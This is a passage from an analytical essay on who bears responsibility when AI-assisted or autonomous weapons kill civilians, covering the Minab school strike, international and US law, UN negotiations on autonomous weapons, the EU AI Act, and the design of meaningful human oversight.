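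The drone did not reach the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The state news agency had first reported two deaths and nine injuries, according to Outlook India.

Those three people died because the drone crashed, apparently not because its software mistook them for a target. The case is therefore weaker evidence of the dangers of autonomous target selection than headlines suggest. A human pilot might have hit the same wall, though one with a working link might have avoided the building or turned back.

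Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended those deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But an artillery crew that shells a petrol station and hits the flats next door has not selected a victim either, and most people would still blame the crew for firing at a petrol station in a city. His argument is stronger for drones that fly behind enemy lines without a communications link, where nobody can find out afterwards what the cameras showed, than for Zaporizhzhia, where the Ukrainians had the wreckage.

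There is no sign that Russia has investigated or punished anyone. The launch crew remains anonymous, so the public can direct its anger only at the Russian state, the drone, or Nvidia, which made the drone's computer module. Nvidia says the module is a consumer product that it does not sell in Russia, and that it cannot track resales.

### Inquiries into the school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157, and the Los Angeles Times reports that at least 123 of them were children.

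The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. Officials involved told the Los Angeles Times that by September it had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, relaying an article in *The Atlantic* from after those elections, says that Central Command had still not published it. The account of the Pentagon's findings below therefore relies on unnamed officials.

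Staff entered the school site into Central Command's Maven software along with many other possible targets. An intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard base. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Compiling such a list had once taken staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

Several people had a chance to notice the mistake. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and that by 2018 its own walls were brightly painted. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a report that targeting staff used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the building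 and its new walls, so the images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the building without making its purpose clear.

Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to the officials, who could not explain why. Palantir, which makes the software, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on a check that nobody had promised them. Palantir has since added functions that check for such inconsistencies.

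Fewer people were also available to catch the error because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No one from any such team reviewed the site, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. That is very likely, but it settles little about who deserves blame. The person who gave final approval may have seen a confirmed military target at the end of a long list, and the crew that launched the missiles had no video of the school. Both that person and the crew could have refused, but they may have had no reason to.

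The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September, seems to be the only official inquiry to have published findings on the strike. It interviewed 73 people for its work on Iran and used a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than that of a criminal trial. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it concluded that the US failure to update its information and confirm that the building was a military target "went beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

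Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* presents the repeated hits as part of the mission's evidence that the strike was intentional. The hits show that US forces meant to strike that building, but not that anyone knew it was a school. The mission's finding of recklessness does not require such knowledge. Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have argued its conclusion more convincingly (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

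The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility or announced any punishment. A lack of punishment may reveal little about fault, as an Army inquiry into another attack in the same war suggests. On March 1, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The unredacted parts of the Army's report recommend no discipline and suggest commendations for the soldiers' response, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that, according to a US official, the inquiry was meant to establish the facts, and identifying misconduct would have required a different type of investigation. Survivors say commanders ignored warnings about the site's weak defences.

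### Control, rank and visibility

| Case | Who could have prevented the harm | Harm | Official finding | Known penalty or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile alarm, 1983 | Petrov, by reporting a false alarm, which he did | None | Sunlight on clouds caused the alarm | Reprimand over his log; prizes decades later |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | The crews, who had about a minute in the Tornado case | Three airmen dead | Problems with software, training and identification | None |
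| Uruzgan, 2010 | The ground commander, and the people who informed him | 15 to 23 dead | Poor reporting by the drone crew and failures in command posts | Four officers reprimanded and two disciplined, none of them in the drone crew |
| Kabul, 2021 | The strike team, which had about eight hours | Ten civilians dead | Honest mistake | None |
| Bakhmut, around 2024 | The people who launched the drones | Two soldiers reportedly dead | None | None |
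| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The people who launched the drone | Three civilians dead | Ukrainian assessment only | None |
| Minab, 2026 | Analysts, targeting staff and commanders | 157 dead | UN: reckless, and probably a war crime; Pentagon: unpublished | None |

The cases in the table are not a representative sample, because cases tend to become famous when many people died, journalists reached the site or an insider talked. Most of them involve the US military, which publishes more about its mistakes than many others do. The table leaves out cases that went unreported, such as an operator sparing a family, or killing one in a village that no reporter can visit. Some penalties may also be hidden in personnel files. For these reasons, the table is not a sound basis for calculating how often militaries punish operators.

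How much control the operators had does not explain these outcomes well. If penalties had depended on control alone, the Kabul strike team, which had eight hours, should have fared worse than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had one minute, but neither seems to have been penalised. Investigators did consider control in their reports. The British board described how little time the Patriot crew had, and McHale criticised the Predator crew for the information it passed on, which was the part of the decision it controlled.

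The officers McChrystal reprimanded included a brigade commander. However, none of the most senior commanders or politicians in these cases are known to have been penalised, even where they had shaped the conditions for a mistake. For example, the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets before the strike on Minab. No junior operator took most of the punishment in any of these cases either, although the idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest that one would. Petrov, whose mistake was an incomplete log, comes closest.

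An officer can also take the blame voluntarily. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported the enemy, he authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and he immediately told his commander that he was responsible for the decision. He could say so because he had given one order to people he knew. In Minab, no one could accurately claim full responsibility because analysts, software engineers, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders each handled part of the decision.

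Public attention seems to have affected whether a military admitted a mistake more than whether it punished anyone. The Pentagon stopped defending the Kabul strike after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements, but it disciplined nobody. Despite worldwide attention to Minab, the US has not yet published a report on it. Praise may depend more on public attention than blame does. Petrov received his prizes only after his story became public. The analyst who noted the changes at the Minab site in 2019 did the job carefully but remains unnamed, and the note never reached the people choosing targets.

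## What law requires of operators and commanders

There seems to be no public record of a criminal conviction over the deaths in any of these cases. To convict, a court needs proof of more than a wrong decision. International law can hold the operator, her commander or their state responsible for an unlawful strike, but the tests differ, and some wrongful approvals meet none of them.

A strike that kills civilians can be lawful. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, largely concerns what attackers know and do before a strike. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, treat a person as a civilian if in doubt, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol,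 but many of its rules also bind states as customary law.

### What a prosecutor must prove about the operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must normally prove that the accused meant to do this, or knew that the harm would follow in the ordinary course of events. An operator who recognises a family in a targeted vehicle and approves the strike anyway meets this test. Her commander's order would not excuse her if she knew it was unlawful.

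Now suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the passengers are civilians, has two minutes to look again, and approves the strike without looking. She is reckless, because she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. ICC judges have read the court's statute as generally excluding recklessness, so the ICC would probably acquit her. But when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo, in 2003, it held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence was not. Under that standard, her approval could be a war crime.

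An operator who never checks the target because the software is usually right is even harder to convict. She does not believe there are civilians in the vehicle, so she does not intend to attack any. At the ICC, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. She may have breached the duty to verify the target, but the Rome Statute does not make that breach a crime in itself. National law can be stricter. The US military can prosecute its members for negligent dereliction of duty, or for involuntary manslaughter if they kill someone through culpable negligence.

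A separate crime covers strikes on a lawful target that cause too much harm to civilians, such as hitting a truck that carries both rockets and a family. The prosecutor must prove that the operator knew the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Proving this would be difficult if her screen showed an estimate of no civilian deaths.

Prosecutions often fail on the question of what the accused knew. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of civilians. Federal prosecutors closed the case the next year because they concluded that he had believed only insurgents were present. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the strike adequately. An operator whose screen labeled a target "military truck" could cite the label as evidence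 of a similar belief. To convict her, a prosecutor would need evidence that she doubted the label, such as a message telling a colleague that she had seen a child.

Courts have less guidance when an operator on the loop lets a strike go ahead. The Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission, so a prosecutor would first have to establish that the operator's failure to press a working stop button can count as directing an attack. The prosecutor would then face the same problem of proving what the operator knew.

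### When a commander answers for an operator

A commander who orders a strike on people she knows to be civilians is directly responsible for it. Under the Rome Statute, she can also be responsible for a crime she did not order, but only if forces under her effective control committed it, she knew or should have known about it, and she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities. Her failure to control her forces properly must also have led to the crime.

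"Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. If two analysts warn a commander that an operator deliberately approves strikes on civilians, and she ignores them, she cannot escape responsibility for the operator's next such strike by saying that she never watched the video. She might have a better defence if nobody had warned her. The Yugoslav tribunal required that a commander have some information that should have alerted them, whereas under the ICC's wording, commanders arguably have to look for such information.

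Under this rule, a commander is not liable for an operator's honest mistake, even if her impossible deadlines caused it, because the operator has committed no crime for which she could share responsibility. The rule allows a commander to be convicted for carelessness about her subordinates' crimes, but not for carelessness that leads innocent subordinates to kill civilians. The dispute over recklessness also affects the commander's liability. If a court treats the operator's reckless approval as a crime, it can consider whether the commander should have prevented it. If the court requires intent, the cases against both probably fail.

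An autonomous weapon raises the same difficulty, since a machine cannot commit a crime. The prosecutor would have to show that the commander was directly responsible, for example because she launched the weapon knowing that it would hit civilians. Suppose she knows that its software mistakes one minibus in 50 for a military truck and that the weapon will encounter 500 minibuses in a year. She can expect about ten mistakes, but she does not know that any particular attack will kill a family. It is unclear whether a court would treat her knowledge of the error rate as knowledge of the deaths.

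A commander's distance from her forces can also help her defence. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority found that the trial judges had misjudged whether he took all reasonable measures, partly because they gave too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. A commander who supervises drone crews by video link has fewer such difficulties, and prosecutors might use records of what she could see as evidence against her.

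### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. A claim against the state requires proof that it breached an obligation, but not that any individual committed a crime. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the law of war must pay compensation where the case demands it.

If the operator approved the strike without looking, her state probably failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, even though she may have committed no war crime. The state is also responsible for the actions of the analyst who left an old map in the database and the official who bought unreliable software. A claimant does not have to determine which of them was most at fault. This makes state responsibility better suited than criminal law to a mistake that many people contributed to, as in Minab.

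If everyone took every feasible precaution and still could not have seen the family, the state may not have breached any obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake always excuses the state. Even a strong claim may never be heard, because international courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and relatives often cannot sue in the attacking state's courts. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected compensation claims over the Kunduz strike, holding that the country's law on official liability did not cover its military operations abroad. Governments sometimes pay relatives voluntarily without admitting to breaking the law.

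### US Directive 3000.09

US forces must also follow the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when, how and why to use the weapon. The directive does not require a person to control the weapon manually or approve each attack.

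Several requirements affect what an operator can know. Operators must have adequate training and learn the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, and its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. Developers must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it, and retest it after its operation changes, including through machine learning. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

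A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only recommends a strike. It creates no new war crime. An operator who ignores it could face discipline, but it does not give the relatives of people killed in a breach a right to sue.

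The January 2023 version still appears to be in force. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and that deadline had passed by late September 2026, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision. It must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so the committees might learn of one before the public does.

### The United Nations draft of December 2025

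States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 18, the central principle on accountability was that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible for their decisions throughout a weapon's life. States would have to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations.

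Under the draft, states "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating weapons within a responsible chain of human command, but only "should" provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and take measures against automation bias. The draft was therefore firmer about holding individuals accountable than about giving them the means to do their jobs. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

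Another part of the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said that states should restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention.

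### From "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment"

The group adopted its final report by consensus, formally on September 4, 2026, although delegates finished in the early hours of the next day. In the final session, "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". According to a participant's account in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, the United States was the main supporter of the new order, followed by the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep the old one.

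Delegates disagreed about whether a person must control the weapon while it operates. Israel's delegate argued that the old phrase encouraged readers to think so, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan its mission and activate it. The British delegate saw human mechanisms of control as only one part of a broader set, and human judgment as the critical part.

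According to OhmyNews, Egypt objected that control means little without judgment, and that a state might claim to comply merely by fitting safety devices to a machine. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the new wording, it is attached only to "judgment".

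Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Ireland and Norway eventually got a sentence into the report, but it seems less demanding. As OhmyNews quotes it, people must use judgment to decide what measures the law requires, however control is exercised, and "implement such measures in practice".

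The Red Cross's position was surprisingly close to the final wording. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but argued that people must control its *effects* in each attack. Suppose a commander sends an unsupervised autonomous weapon to attack military trucks on one road between two and three in the morning. Those limits might satisfy the law if she has good reason to think that no civilians will use the road. The same limits would not be enough if refugees travel on it every night, even if the weapon shuts down promptly at three.

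The new phrase therefore directs attention to the person who sets the limits, which seems right when an operator has too little time to intervene. An operator who is watching, sees children and has enough time to intervene is not excused, because the existing duty to cancel an attack still applies. Turkey recorded its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

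### What the final report left out

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The main changes that affect responsibility were:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Draft before the final session | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
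| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Traceability and explainability | Absent | Included | Removed |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Restricted | Restricted | Removed |

In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the December draft had dropped traceability and explainability, which were in an earlier version. Both were back by July, when the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The final report includes none of the four terms.

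If a weapon is traceable, investigators can reconstruct what happened. If it is explainable, they can also find out why it selected a particular vehicle. Mexico's delegate linked these qualities to accountability. The report is not binding, so the deletion ends no existing duty, and a state that fails to verify its targets is still responsible even if its weapon is not traceable. OhmyNews's writer therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody can be held responsible without traceability. But investigators who cannot reconstruct an attack will find it harder to prove a breach, or to clear an operator whose veto never reached the weapon. The report retains a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the group's chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That requirement helps people deciding whether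 to launch the weapon more than those who investigate afterwards.

In the December draft, states were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command, but this wording was later deleted. It would have recognised that a commander's decision involves more than legal compliance, though it would not have given an operator a right to refuse a lawful strike she thought wrong.

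According to Human Rights Watch, another change left the final text covering only international humanitarian law, not all international law. The chair, however, described the text's standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include other rules, such as some human rights law.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon also affects what an operator's approval means. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by an operator. A weapon that attacks only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people falls outside the definition. Pakistan worried that the group might include everyone who matches a profile, for example people with uniforms or guns. The chair put on record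 that the phrase means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon picks its own targets. An operator who approves a strike on three trucks she has identified is therefore in a different position from one who approves "military trucks". But the chair's explanation is a recorded understanding, not part of the definition, and states may contest it later.

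### Two more years

In November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group will recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Until states agree on something further, operators and commanders have the same legal duties as before.

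Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. Anews reports that 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but those states did not necessarily support a binding one.

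Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues that without one each country will interpret the law in its own way. There is some evidence for this. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the United Kingdom uses the standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states advocate "meaningful human control". An operator who meets one standard might not meet another, even within an alliance.

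The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that adds to existing law. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the Red Cross doubts that they could reliably spare civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The Red Cross's working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus may have been a lawful target when someone approved the attack but not when the weapon arrives, which is much less likely to happen with a tank.

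The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, Al-Monitor reported in March. The US delegation has disputed that the law of war requires "human judgment and control". It called this a new term that states interpret differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, and preferred to spell out existing rules and specific measures to follow them. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

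The American objection to vague terms is reasonable, since operators need to know what to do and "meaningful control" is too vague to guide them. But the objection is hard to reconcile with the directive's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and with the removal of traceability, which was fairly specific. Under Russia's position, each military would decide whether its own supervision is adequate. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, so the best argument for a treaty is that it could require time limits, working stop controls and records that help people obey that law and help investigators find out whether they did. The September report includes only some of these measures. An analysis from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, describes the report as doing little more than restating existing law.

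### Police and border surveillance in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules on human oversight of some surveillance, but they do not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can apply when an army lends a drone to the police to search a crowd for a suspect, so the same operator could work under different rules depending on the task.

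Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties fall on organisations and not on the overseer personally, so the Act does not determine when she is to blame for a mistake.

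Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, which is recognising people from a distance, such as by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a police drone's software matches a man in a crowd to a wanted murderer, one officer's approval is not enough. The check is most useful if the second officer doesn't know what the first decided, since she might otherwise simply agree.

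EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police work, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The Act also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, but allows it for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack.

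The two-person check also does not apply when software detects an object or an unidentified person. If a police drone flags a man on a roof as possibly holding a rifle, it has not identified him, so one officer may confirm the alert alone. Border authorities' systems for detecting people are generally high-risk, so Article 14's ordinary oversight rules apply to them, but a police system that only detects weapons might not be high-risk.

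The oversight rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification and border surveillance, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, officers who confirm face matches therefore have to rely mainly on other law, such as data protection rules and national police law, to protect them from being the only person who checks a match.

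## Designing oversight in which praise and blame are fair

The EU's two-person check would achieve little if both officers had four seconds to judge the same blurred photograph. Laws can require a person to oversee a system, but militaries, police forces and manufacturers have to make the oversight work. If they do it badly, people will keep praising and blaming operators for outcomes they could hardly affect.

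### Tracking and tracing

Many states and campaigners call the goal of good oversight "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns the phrase into two conditions that engineers can design for. It builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to leave the house, so the process behind his actions does not respond well enough to reasons. The paper extends this idea to processes that include software, weapons and several people.

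Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. A system that fires on a vehicle meets this condition only if it would have held fire had there been children inside. A good record does not prove that it would. They describe software that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Targeting software could similarly learn to recognise military trucks by the muddy roads on which soldiers had photographed them, and then label a minibus on a muddy road as a truck.

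The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know the software's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software. Nobody then meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

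Neither condition requires an operator to approve each strike. The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide shortly before every attack, whereas Mark Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance and in advance, but doubt that commanders are ready to do so. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge how accurate it is, whether civilians are likely to be present, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

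The conditions also don't guarantee that a strike is right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, since the weapon does what she wants and the blame traces back to her. A junior engineer who understands the weapon's flaws, feels responsible and warns her superiors in vain seems to meet the tracing condition, but it would be unfair to blame her for a strike she had no power to prevent.

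### Four conditions for an effective operator

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, include the power that the engineer lacks. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions, any of which an operator may fail to meet even when every strike requires her click:

| Condition | What the operator needs | How a required click can fall short |
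|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A veto that prevents the strike | The link is down, or another unit attacks anyway |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the vehicle, the software and her options | She sees only the label "military truck" |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and carry out her decision | She is on her 300th vehicle of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent wrongful deaths while doing her job | Her promotion depends on how many strikes she approves |

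According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for preventing a harm, and the fourth makes her effective at preventing it. This fits the earlier cases fairly well. The careful operator could not have known about the family under the tarpaulin, so she was not responsible for saving them. An operator who knows about the family and can save them but doesn't care is responsible but ineffective. The definition needs an addition to cover the operator who skipped her briefing, because her ignorance is her own fault.

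An operator who approves whatever appears on her screen also makes the system fail the tracking test. If the software missed children in the vehicle, she would still approve the strike. The military could truthfully report that a named person had approved every strike, but the strikes would be no more responsive to the presence of children than those of an unsupervised weapon.

### How many real options remain

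Extra buttons don't necessarily give an operator more choice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. An unpleasant option can still be real, such as a veto that infuriates a colonel but stops the missile.

For a single vehicle, two real options may be enough. A third, "wait and look again", would help an operator who is unsure, but the vehicle may get away in the meantime.

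In the delivery-drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that removing options significantly improved accuracy only when a single option was left, which also made people feel much less responsible. The researchers ask whether it makes sense to require human oversight if the safest design leaves the person nothing to decide. That person would add no safety but could still become a scapegoat. The researchers also worry that designers might add pseudo-choices to make oversight look real.

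The experiment cannot show that removing all choice is the safest design, because its simulated AI was always right. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, a person who always clicked the one option it offered would have been too. She could have done better only by rejecting its mistakes. Designers would learn more by giving an operator a working veto over software that makes mistakes, then counting how many she catches.

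Restriction can also improve decisions while leaving a choice. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose a burning tile to extinguish. An AI scored each possible choice, and the software faded out those that scored too far below the best. Leaving out a small random adjustment, it kept every option $a$ for which

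$$q(a) \geq q_{\text{best}} - \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the AI's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall it allows. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the player can choose any burning tile. When it is 0, only the AI's favourite normally remains. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The AI was much better at the game than unaided players, but people still improved on it slightly when they could choose among its better options.

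The game was simple, and Straitouri and colleagues did not report how responsible the players felt. Their design also prevents a player from choosing a faded tile, even if she has a good reason to. A targeting system could reasonably fade out the option of a large bomb when the target is next to a school, but the operator should always be able to veto the strike.

### Time to decide

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* cites a NATO research group's view that people have meaningful control only if they can make informed choices in time to influence the system. An operator's time to do this begins when she has a usable picture and ends when a command can no longer reach the weapon. If a rule guarantees her 30 seconds but the video takes 29 seconds to load, she has only one second to decide and act.

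The right minimum time for checking depends on the task. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, describe a drone meant to find wounded soldiers and help a medic decide whom to treat first. They suggest setting auditable limits for the time this takes and for the medic's workload. Their paper reports no test results, but a military could set a minimum in a similar way, by measuring how long trained crews need to catch known errors in recorded footage. The minimum would give operators time to check, but they may spend it just waiting.

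Designers also have to decide whether a strike lapses or goes ahead when the operator doesn't respond in time. A slow operator may let a truck full of rockets escape if the strike lapses, or kill a family if it goes ahead. Lapsing is the fairer default when nobody is in immediate danger, but a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

*Meaningful Human Command (2026)* argues that direct human control cancels the speed advantage that militaries want from AI, and proposes that people direct the mission instead of controlling each action. For the ship, this is more honest than asking an operator to approve shots she has no time to assess. The people directing the mission would have to set strict limits in advance, such as those Enemark mentions on duration, area and target types, and they would deserve the blame if those limits were careless.

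### Information from another source

A software label can influence an operator before she has looked at the vehicle properly. Sterz and colleagues compare this to a judge who sees a defendant's high risk score and then pays more attention to facts that fit it. They suggest having people reach their own answer before they see the software's. This order seems to partly reduce the effect, although people like the system less.

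Having the operator answer before the software may not help much if she has nothing to check the software against. Participants in Holbrook's drone simulation answered first and still often switched to the robot's answer. An operator therefore probably needs the original video, and ideally a second camera angle, more than she needs to answer first.

A second source also has to be independent. Two maps that draw on the same outdated database can both show a school as a military base. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. If an operator asks whether the software confuses minibuses with trucks and gets a false answer, she has a good excuse, but the person who gave her the answer does not.

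Hiding the label until she has decided takes more time and could deprive her of a useful warning. As a compromise, the system could show signs of civilians immediately but delay recommendations to strike. This would encourage vetoes, so it would suit a search for one suspect in a crowded city better than defence against incoming missiles.

### Freedom to veto

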